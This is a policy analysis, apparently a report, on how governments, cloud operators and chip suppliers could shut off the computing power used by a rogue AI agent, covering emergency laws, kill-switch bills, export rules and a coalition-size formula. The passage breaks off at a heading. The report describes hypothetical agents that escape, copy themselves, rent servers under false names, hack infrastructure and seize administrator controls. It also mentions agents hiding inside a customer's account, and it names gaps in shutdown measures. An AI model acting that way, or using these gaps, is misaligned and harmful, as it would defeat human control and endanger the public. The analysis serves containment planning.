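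It couldn't stop there, because the agent might have copies at other companies. If Yotta had 65% of the mission's chips, the other 14 companies would have an average of about 1,100 each, enough for each to run about 140 copies of a model that needs eight chips.

If each company independently had a 90% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that all 15 Indian companies would do so is 21%, compared with 53% for Japan's six subsidised companies, 73% for the three that run South Korea's GPUs, and 81% for two operators in Abu Dhabi. On average, one or two of the Indian companies would miss the deadline. These would probably be small, since a small IT firm is less likely than Tata Communications to have senior engineers on duty at night. Each reseller would also require an additional call.

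A subsidy programme at least gives the government a list of companies to contact. MeitY has a contract with each company, so it could collect emergency phone numbers in advance and send one instruction to all of them. A government that has not subsidised private clouds may not know how many operate in its country.

Spreading chips over small operators also limits what an agent can gain from a break-in. An agent that took over the administrative controls of an Indian company with 1,100 GPUs would have far fewer chips than one that took over Stargate UAE. This protection is weaker against an agent that rents chips, because it could open accounts at several companies.

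## What an operator can be made to do, and what it would rather do

An operator can stop a customer's work within minutes, usually without knowing what the work is. It is much more willing to suspend one account than to shut down a whole building. Several governments already have emergency laws that would let them order either, but legislators wrote these laws for human attackers and disasters, so a rogue AI agent doesn't always meet the conditions.

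### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud operators can play in regulating AI. As securers, they protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used which machines. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and the kind of work they are doing. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access. Enforcement depends on the records, because an operator must be able to link a machine to an account to suspend the right customer.

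To bill customers, operators already record the name and payment details on each account (which may be false or stolen) and how many chips it used for how long. They can also measure how heavily the chips are used, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale. But operators can't currently check which model it is without looking at the customer's code or data, which they generally promise not to do. Some customers also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing.

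An operator is unlikely to spot a rogue AI agent from its power use, because an agent running fifty copies of itself would look much like a small company running a chatbot. Heavy scanning of outside networks might stand out, but the first clue will more likely come from a victim or the model's developer. If either provides a network address and a time, the operator can look up who was using that address then.

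The quality of the records depends partly on the country. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud companies to keep customers' verified names, contact details and network addresses for at least five years. The United States has no similar rule. Heim and colleagues based their American case study on Executive Order 14110, under which cloud companies would have had to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the detailed rule the Commerce Department had proposed seems never to have taken effect. The screening rules in the EU's gigafactory tender come closer to what Heim and colleagues recommend, but no gigafactory exists yet.

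### Suspending, isolating and cutting power

The simplest measure is to suspend the account. The operator's software ends the customer's jobs, refuses its logins and takes back the servers. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and operators routinely do it to customers who don't pay. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an operator can shut off rented computing power at any stage, whereas a government can't take back a chip after a company has exported it. The agent may have other accounts at the same company, so the operator should also look for accounts that share a payment card or login address with the suspended one.

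Operators can also leave the servers switched on and block their network traffic. The agent keeps running but can't attack anyone or copy itself elsewhere. Investigators can then save the contents of the servers' memory, which may include the model's weights and a record of what the agent was doing. They would lose that evidence if someone switched the servers off first.

Cutting the power is cruder, but it works even if the agent has taken over the operator's administrator accounts, because a technician can open a circuit breaker without logging in to anything. The technician also has to disconnect the batteries and generators. But a power cut stops every server in the hall, even if the agent is using only one. At the 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's order, a 1-megawatt hall would hold roughly 300 to 435 accelerators, or about 40 to 55 servers with eight chips each.

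Suspension also harms a legitimate customer when an agent hides inside that customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal in July. Suspending the whole account would have stopped the customer's work. The operator can avoid this by isolating only the affected servers, if it knows which ones they are.

### One order in Australia

Australia has one of the clearest laws for this purpose. Suppose a rogue AI agent rents eight servers from an Australian neocloud under a false name and uses them to break into the control systems of an electricity company. The company reports the intrusion to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency. ASD traces the attack to a network address that belongs to the neocloud.

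ASD would start by phoning the neocloud, whose terms of service almost certainly forbid hacking and false names. The neocloud can therefore suspend the account without an order, and it probably would. Heim and colleagues note that operators can act on information from law enforcement as well as on what they find themselves. In most cases, ASD would not need to do anything beyond the call.

If the neocloud refuses, the government can use the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which parliament strengthened in 2021. The home affairs minister can authorise the head of the department to direct a company to do something specific, such as disconnecting eight named servers. The minister must be satisfied that the incident is affecting critical infrastructure and seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or national security. The minister can use this power only if no other regulatory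 system can deal with the incident effectively and the company is unwilling or unable to do so itself.

The minister normally has to consult the company first, but can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose, and can give the authorisation orally. An employee who ignores the direction risks up to two years in prison. The attack has to affect critical infrastructure, and the neocloud has to belong to one of the sectors in the Act, which include data storage and processing, but the neocloud's own machines don't have to count as critical infrastructure.

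The neocloud may be willing but unable to comply, for instance because the agent has locked its staff out. ASD specialists can then enter the site and disconnect the machines, but the home affairs minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister to authorise this. If all three are reachable, they could probably authorise it within a few hours. Sending people to the building might take longer.

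The Act would be much harder to use against an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody. Using it requires an incident that harms or is about to harm critical infrastructure, and an agent that earns money and rents more servers may not have caused one. The government could still tell the neocloud what it suspects, but the neocloud would decide whether to act.

### Emergency powers in other countries

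Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States also have laws under which the government could order a data centre to act, though none of these laws mentions rogue AI.

| Country | Law | Who can invoke it | Main conditions | Would a rogue AI agent meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Home affairs minister | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure; operator unwilling or unable to respond | Yes, once it attacks infrastructure |
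| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act 2018, section 23 | Minister responsible for cybersecurity | "Serious and imminent threat" to essential services, national security, the economy or public safety | Probably, even before an attack |
| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security; existing laws too slow or weak | Only if the threat is severe |
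| United States | International Emergency Economic Powers Act 1977 | President | "Unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad; a foreign interest in the property | Often not |

Singapore's power is the broadest. The minister can sign a certificate directing any person or organisation to take whatever measures are necessary against a threat to computers. The minister doesn't have to show that the operator has refused to help, and the law protects people who comply in good faith from lawsuits. An agent copying itself across a cloud could plausibly count as a serious and imminent threat even if it hasn't yet attacked anyone.

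The British government would have to write emergency regulations, which can include almost anything needed to deal with the emergency. A minister could make them within hours, but they lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. No government has used the power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers may be reluctant to use it over a few rented servers.

The American law is a poor fit because it deals with foreign threats. It lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If a foreign company had rented the servers, American operators would have to stop serving it as soon as the government put it on a sanctions list. But if an agent escaped from a Californian laboratory and rented servers in Texas under an invented name, there might be no foreigner involved. Federal investigators would do better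 to ask a judge for a warrant to seize evidence of a crime such as hacking. They can get one by phone in urgent cases, but they would normally need one for each site.

### Proposed shutdown laws in Britain and the United States

Legislators in both countries have proposed more specific powers. In Britain they have tried to add them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under the country's main cybersecurity rules. The Bill covers sites with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A commercial site with fewer than about 300 accelerators could therefore fall outside the data-centre rules, although it could run 37 copies of a model that needs eight chips. Some of these sites might still be covered as cloud services, which Britain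 already regulates.

The government's version of the Bill would let ministers give directions to a regulated company when a compromise of its systems threatens national security. This power would probably cover an agent that has broken into a data centre. It is less clear that the power would cover one that has rented a server there, because the operator's systems would be working normally.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to go further with an amendment supported by several parties. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system in it. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open for the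 minister's orders and hold regular exercises. If an operator disobeyed, officials could close the premises or turn off the machines themselves. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

The amendment's definitions might not cover a rogue AI agent. The emergency has to involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, defined as a system made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An agent that rents servers to run copies of itself isn't available to anyone. A court might interpret the definition broadly enough to include it, but an operator that wanted to keep its machines running could argue that the agent isn't covered.

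Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. The government rejected it, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, gives the government's further reason that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is true of any country acting alone, but it isn't a reason for Britain to lack the power to do its part in a joint effort.

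On October 12, 2026, the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill and that two of its agencies were considering how to respond to incidents with autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment a week later would help the government find out how AI incidents happen. Better information would help with tracing an agent but would not give the government the power to stop one.

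The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has nearly the opposite problem to Sobel's amendment. It would let the homeland security secretary issue an order in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That describes a rogue AI agent well. A company that received an order could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

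However, the bill applies only to companies that operate a very expensive AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. CoreWeave earns far more than that, but mostly by renting out machines. The secretary could not use the bill to make CoreWeave drop a customer unless it also sold access to such a system on a large scale. But the bill lets the Department of Homeland Security update the definition of a covered company every year, so the department might be able to include companies like CoreWeave.

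Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would have to carry out the order and that the government wouldn't get a switch of its own. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the first few hours. Requiring the company to prepare a way to stop the system in advance could still save time, because its engineers wouldn't have to work one out during an attack.

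### What operators stand to lose

Suspending one suspicious account costs an operator very little. A server with eight H100s brings in about $330 a day at the lowest Indian bid for reserved capacity. Nebius earned an average of about $6.4 million a day from its whole business in the second quarter of 2026. An operator that would suspend a customer renting one server after a phone call might go to court before closing a site that earns millions.

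Cloud companies commonly promise in their contracts that a service will be available at least 99.9% of the month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If they miss the target, they owe customers refunds or credits. The contracts usually make an exception for customers who break the rules, and often one for government orders. A written order may therefore be more useful to an operator than an informal request, even one it agrees with, because the operator can show the order to customers whose work it stopped.

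Large customers have more influence. An operator may depend on one or two anchor customers, which rent much of a site for years and help the operator borrow the money to build it. For example, if the suspicious activity came from the American client due to take most of Humain's new capacity in mid-2027, Humain would want to be very sure before it disconnected anything. It would probably ask the client to investigate first, which could take hours or days.

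An operator has a different reason to be reluctant to cut the power if the hall also runs public services or defence work. Shutting down a hospital system or a military planning tool could do more immediate harm than the agent. TechRadar makes a similar point about businesses, which it says need to be able to cut off one system without affecting the others. This is a good reason to suspend or isolate the agent instead, but neither method helps much if the agent controls the software that carries it out. The operator could reduce the problem by keeping essential services in a separate hall with its own power supply.

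Operators also have reason to fear false alarms. If a neocloud had closed a site because of the rumour that a superintelligence was behind the American outages of November 2026, it would have lost revenue and perhaps customers, and gained no goodwill in return. An operator that waits for better evidence risks much less if there turns out to be no rogue agent, which will usually be the case.

Governments can change these incentives. A fine of $20 million a day, as in the American bill, would be about three times what Nebius earned per day, so it should outweigh the lost revenue of almost any neocloud. Fines are less useful when an operator has honest doubts, and protection from lawsuits or a promise of compensation may do more. Singapore's law already offers protection from lawsuits, and the rejected British proposals show what compensation could look like. Neither measure would win back a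 customer who had moved to a competitor.

### Whether state ownership helps

A neocloud has the strongest commercial reasons to keep a site running, but no reason to protect a customer who used a stolen card. A subsidised private operator has the same commercial motives, but it also has to please the government, which can withhold payments or remove it from the programme. The Indian government, for instance, therefore has some influence over its 15 approved companies even where the law is unclear.

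State-owned operators are harder to assess. In their favour, a government that owns the machines can instruct the management to stop them without an emergency law. Publicly owned supercomputers also have vetted users and no rental income to lose, and the European shutdowns of May 2020 are the best evidence that their operators will disconnect them.

But these advantages exist mostly because the machines serve researchers. Humain is also state-owned, but it has foreign customers to keep and growth targets to meet. A Saudi regulator who wanted to close one of its sites would have to oppose its chairman, the crown prince. A fine would achieve little, because the money would move from one part of the state to another.

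A state may also shield a machine for strategic reasons. If a foreign government reports a rogue AI agent in a data centre that does defence work, the host may suspect that the report is a pretext to inspect the site or interrupt the work. It may not want to admit that an agent got in. If it built the data centre so that nobody abroad could switch it off, complying would be embarrassing. This is speculation, since no state is known to have refused to shut down a rogue AI agent, but states have often been secretive about accidents at their military and nuclear sites.

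One advantage of private ownership for a coalition is that the operator might act even if the host government doesn't. Suppose that either could stop the machines, and that each has a 90% chance of acting within a day. If their decisions are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one will act. When the state is the operator, there is only one decision, so the chance is 90%. In practice, a private operator would often follow its government's lead, so the real difference is smaller.

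State ownership probably makes a shutdown easier at research centres and harder at strategic or commercial sites. A coalition should therefore consider who uses a machine before who owns it, and also where the agent is doing harm. A state whose own power grid is under attack will close its data centre quickly, and its control over the operator will help. If the victims are all abroad, the same control lets the state refuse, and the victims' governments would have to find another way to put pressure on it.

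## Authority from abroad: the operator's home country and the chip supplier

When a host government refuses to stop a machine on its soil, another government may be able to stop it through the company that runs it. The United States is best placed to do this because American companies run a large share of the data centres in other countries. Counting host countries therefore overstates how many governments would have to act. The country that supplied the chips also has some influence, but that influence usually takes months to have an effect.

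### Territory and nationality

International law lets a state claim authority on several grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies both principles to data centres. The territorial principle gives authority to the host government, and the nationality principle gives it to the operator's home government.

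The mention of effects gives a country under attack a claim as well. It could charge a foreign hacker with a crime, for example. But it cannot enforce its claim abroad, whereas the home government can fine the company until an engineer at headquarters logs in and suspends the customer. This works only if headquarters has administrator access to the machines.

Some of these powers are already law. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they control, even if stored abroad, and Richardson and colleagues note that China has passed similar laws. Such laws could help investigators get an operator's logs. Sanctions are the closest equivalent for stopping a customer's work. Most American sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so the government might have to pressure the parent company.

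A cloud company can quickly cut off a customer in another country. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. The EU apparently had enough influence over Microsoft because the company does a lot of business there, even though its home country is the United States.

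### How much foreign capacity American companies run

Richardson and colleagues studied how often data centres outside the United States have foreign operators. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and checking every entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. The projects represent about $360 billion of actual and planned investment. Few owners disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

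| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the investment, because their projects are much larger than average. Chinese companies have 5% of the investment, and only about 1% is outside China. Richardson and colleagues warn that they probably missed a lot of Chinese capacity, since China publishes little about it.

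The 36% of investment with no identified operator makes these results much less precise. The American share is 48% if none of that investment has an American operator and 84% if all of it does. American companies account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator, but it would be risky to apply that figure to the rest, because American hyperscalers usually announce their own data centres. A project with no named operator is therefore probably less likely to have an American one, and the true share may be above 48% but well below 75%.

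The unidentified operators matter more for another of the paper's conclusions, that foreign control may dominate in practice. Excluding Chinese companies in China, foreign operators have about 49% of the investment, so domestic operators would have about 51% if all the unidentified ones were domestic. The data therefore show that American operators run a very large part of this capacity, but not that foreign operators run most of it.

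Other weaknesses could bias the estimate of the American share in either direction. The search was for "sovereign compute projects", so it may have missed ordinary commercial sites, many of which are American. Investment can also be a poor guide to the number of chips, as the Abu Dhabi cloud showed. And the data end before the launch of Stargate UAE, which will have American operators, and Humain, which runs its own cloud.

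The researchers also define an operator broadly, including companies that run the building as well as those that provide cloud services. Equinix, one of the American companies on their list, mainly leases space to customers who bring their own servers. It could cut a tenant's power, but it couldn't suspend one of the tenant's customers.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, then add 48% of the remaining 46%. Using the American share of AI investment instead gives 80%. But Synergy's figure covers large data centres of all kinds, so Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has three quarters of AI computing power seems more relevant. Adding 56% of the 10% that lies outside the United States and China gives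 about 81%. Even if every unidentified operator of an AI project were American, the total would rise only to about 83%.

The missing operators therefore make little difference to the world total but a large difference to the 10%. American companies may run between 56% and 81% of that 10%, and the US government would need help to stop the remaining 19% to 44%.

The paper also found American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, Chinese but not American operators in eight, and both in five (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia). Many of these countries may also have domestic operators. Where an American company runs all the capacity that a rogue AI agent could rent, a coalition that includes the United States may not need the host government.

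### What a chip supplier can withhold

Even a machine with a domestic operator usually contains American chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, or about 49 projects. The true share is probably higher, because some entries, such as a planned machine in north-western Spain, don't specify the accelerators. In the 775-project dataset, every AI project with GPU information used American designs.

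More than three fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. These partners do very different things. Oracle can suspend a customer if it runs the cloud, while Dell or HPE may have delivered the servers and left. CNAS argues that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American clouds only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. The country does still depend on American technology for future growth, but an American company can no longer stop a customer today.

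As in the Gulf, blocking new shipments would not stop the chips already installed. Withholding spare parts would take effect slowly. If 10% of a site's chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace any, more than 99% would still be working after a month.

The supplier could even help the agent by withholding software updates. The machines would keep running the old software without fixes for newly discovered security flaws, and so be easier to break into. The supplier could do more good by sending engineers to help the operator regain control.

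Over a year, however, the supplier's influence is strong. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a country that got no new chips would lose more than two thirds of its share of world capacity in 12 months. A threat to withhold chips might therefore get a quick response if the supplier's government had made it clear in advance.

### Rules for tracking chips

Chip suppliers may soon know more about where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require checks that exported AI chips haven't gone to countries such as China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these could be inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

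Location signals can work by timing. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. That rules out China but not southern Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its later actions suggest he was right. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits (Eastland, *US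 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 4, 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland adds that leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed later agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon.

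Even then, it may take a while to have any effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March committee version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, also worries that owners could hide chips before "periodic" inspections unless these are unannounced. The March text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so a chip that stays where it is might never need a tracker.

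Tracking would help compute denial mainly by providing a better list of where accelerators are and who has them. Investigators could use the list to find the operator of a site that no public source mentions. Tracking wouldn't show which customer is using a chip or what the chip is running, and it couldn't shut a chip down. A remote off switch could, but Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no such switch and shouldn't have one. Its main argument was that hackers might find a way to use the switch, which a rogue AI agent might also do.

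### Customers, machines and operators in different countries

Remote renting can involve another government. Suppose a Brazilian company rents servers from Nebius at Oxagon. The Brazilian government could find out whether the customer is a real company and who has been using its password, but unlike the Saudi and Dutch governments, it couldn't order Nebius to suspend the account.

Chinese companies have rented a lot of capacity in this way, because the United States won't let them buy the best American chips. Tan (2026) describes two cases in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

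In the Indonesian case, the operator bought the chips only after it found the Chinese customer, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The deal covered 32 large Nvidia systems and was worth up to $100 million. A census would count these chips as Indonesian, although a company in Shanghai was using them.

If a rogue AI agent were hiding inside a contract of this size, the operator might see only one customer. The customer's own records would show which employee or program had started the suspicious work, and those records might be in China. The operator could still cut off all compute under the contract without Chinese help, but China's government might interpret that as a trade measure.

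The United States has recently claimed authority over rentals of this kind. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, or to companies with a parent there.

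The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting work between them. Even if each Blackwell chip counted as only one H100, INF Tech's rental would be three times the threshold and Tencent's 20 times.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. An operator abroad needs US permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The US government is claiming some authority over how a foreign company uses its own machines in its own country, because of where the chips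 came from. This goes further than its approvals for chip buyers in the Gulf.

BIS may not have the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise cloud companies that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS also asked Congress for a new law, which suggests it thought it needed one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now holds that rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since October 2023, and is openly sceptical of that position. In May, Tan had called the rentals "perfectly legal".

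BIS wanted the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote use of controlled chips as it regulates shipments of them. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. The AI Overwatch Act may still achieve some of its aims, since it also deals with Chinese companies' remote access and is part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act.

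None of these measures targets rogue AI agents. An agent that rented 40 servers in the name of an invented Brazilian company would stay below the threshold and seem to come from a country the rental limit doesn't cover. But the customer checks could still help. Suppliers are now supposed to record how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and a data centre that won't explain its checks may have trouble buying chips. That gives neoclouds a commercial reason to check their customers, even in countries that don't require it.

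BIS could presumably write a similar rule against serving a rogue AI agent. The threat of losing access to American chips would then apply to almost every operator outside China. But an operator that ignored the rule would face penalties only weeks or months later, so the rule would mainly be useful for getting operators to prepare.

Tan also gives reasons to be careful with rental controls. Vetting customers is expensive, and customers can evade it by using shell companies. If the rules become too burdensome, data centres in Southeast Asia may switch to Chinese chips. Few of those are available for export at the moment, but a widespread switch would weaken US leverage over these operators. If Chinese AI companies stopped renting from American clouds, the US government would also lose a source of information about them, since US surveillance law lets it collect data from those clouds on foreigners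 abroad.

### Clouds that the American supplier can't switch off

Many governments consider this kind of foreign authority a threat. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French public data stored with Microsoft would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, but added that this had never happened. If Microsoft has to obey a valid American order to hand over files, it would probably also have to obey one to suspend an account.

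French companies offer a way around this. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software in France, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. Their own employees operate the machines and check the American supplier's updates before installing them. To get the French government's highest security label for clouds, a company must keep each non-EU shareholder below 25% and all of them together below 40%.

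If the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off a customer of Bleu, Microsoft would have no account to suspend. It could stop sending updates, but the customer's program would keep running. For compute denial, Bleu is therefore a French operator with an American supplier, even though its customers use Microsoft's products. A coalition that wanted the customer cut off quickly would have to ask Bleu or the French government.

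Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is less independent because Amazon owns all of it. Its staff live in the EU, and it is supposed to keep working even if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon. But the US government could order the parent company to cut off a customer there, and the German managers might then have to decide whether German law allowed them to obey, a situation nobody seems to have tested.

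In April 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The promise to go to court covers a general shutdown, and Microsoft can still suspend a single customer who breaks its rules. But if a coalition wanted to close a whole European site, an order from Washington might lead to weeks of litigation, so an order from the host government would probably be faster.

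Blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws or orders, are another obstacle. The EU's 1996 blocking statute covers only listed American sanctions laws, mostly about Cuba and Iran, so it wouldn't apply to an order about a rogue AI agent unless the EU added the law behind that order to the list. China's laws are broader. Its commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and companies need official approval to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts.

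An operator can often avoid such a conflict by acting on its own terms of service. These laws forbid a company to obey a foreign order, but they don't generally require it to keep serving a customer who used a false name or attacked someone. A coalition might therefore do better to send the operator evidence of the agent's activity than to have a foreign government issue a formal order. This wouldn't solve the problem of getting records out of China.

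The share of sovereign AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. This may also weaken American authority, but probably not by much yet, because this is a share of projects, not of accelerators. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, could hold more accelerators than 100 machines the size of Poland's Helios.

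## Calculating how many governments would have to act

Either the host government or the operator's home government can often have a machine stopped, so a coalition usually needs fewer governments than there are host countries. The number needed depends on how unevenly capacity is spread and how much the coalition can safely leave running.

### The formula

To find the minimum coalition, rank governments by the share of rentable capacity that each can order off, then add the shares from the top until they reach the target. If r is the share that the coalition leaves running, the target is 1 − r. The minimum coalition is the smallest number N for which

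s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≥ 1 − r

where s₁ is the largest government's share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. A coalition that can leave 10% running has a target of 90%. The right value of r depends on how much capacity a rogue AI agent needs, which nobody knows, so it makes sense to try more than one.

In *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee proposed almost the same measure for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin. They count the fewest participants who together have 51% of a blockchain's capacity, and allow for other thresholds. The answer depends on who counts as a participant, and they note that China alone would have been enough when they wrote if the participants were countries rather than miners (the people who run Bitcoin's computers).

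### Two worked cases

The shares in the two cases below were invented for this reference as an illustration. In Case A, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, the United States has 75% of capacity, China has 15%, and twenty other countries have 0.5% each. In Case B, accelerators have spread further, so the United States has 60%, China still has 15%, and twenty-five others have 1% each. For now, we assume that each government can order the shutdown of only the machines on its own territory.

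| Case | Target | Sum of shares | Governments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75 + 15 = 90 | 2 |
| A | 99% | 75 + 15 + (18 × 0.5) = 99 | 20 |
| B | 90% | 60 + 15 + (15 × 1) = 90 | 17 |
| B | 99% | 60 + 15 + (24 × 1) = 99 | 26 |

Moving from Case A to Case B adds fifteen governments to the minimum coalition at the 90% target but only six at 99%. The increase is smaller at 99% because the coalition already needs 20 of the 22 host countries in Case A. In Case B it needs 26 of 27. At strict targets, the minimum coalition is therefore close to the number of host countries, however small most of them are.

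A coalition must include every government whose share is larger than r. China's share is 15%, so it is indispensable at both targets. At a target of 80%, a coalition could leave China out, but replacing it would take ten small hosts in Case A (11 governments instead of 2) and fifteen in Case B (21 instead of 7).

### How much the answer depends on the data

Case A needs only two governments because the American and Chinese shares add up to exactly 90%. If they added up to 89.9%, it would need three. According to newer shares that Epoch AI published in October 2026 from its customs database, the United States has 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China has about 10%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. If twenty countries split that 18% equally, a 90% coalition would need eleven governments. If one of them had 8%, three would be enough. So a coalition would learn more from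 good figures for the few largest hosts after China than from a complete list of small ones.

Small errors in the data matter when the threshold is 99%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is almost 4% of the estimated world total, and almost four times the 1% that a 99% coalition could leave running. Anyone counting chips from export records might attribute the smuggled ones to the wrong government.

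The world also does not seem to be heading towards Case B. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reports Epoch's yearly figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If that is right, the American share has grown while other governments announced their programmes. The forecast from Europe 2031 falls between the two cases. I therefore treat Case B as what might happen if national programmes did much better than they have so far.

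### Adding authority through operators

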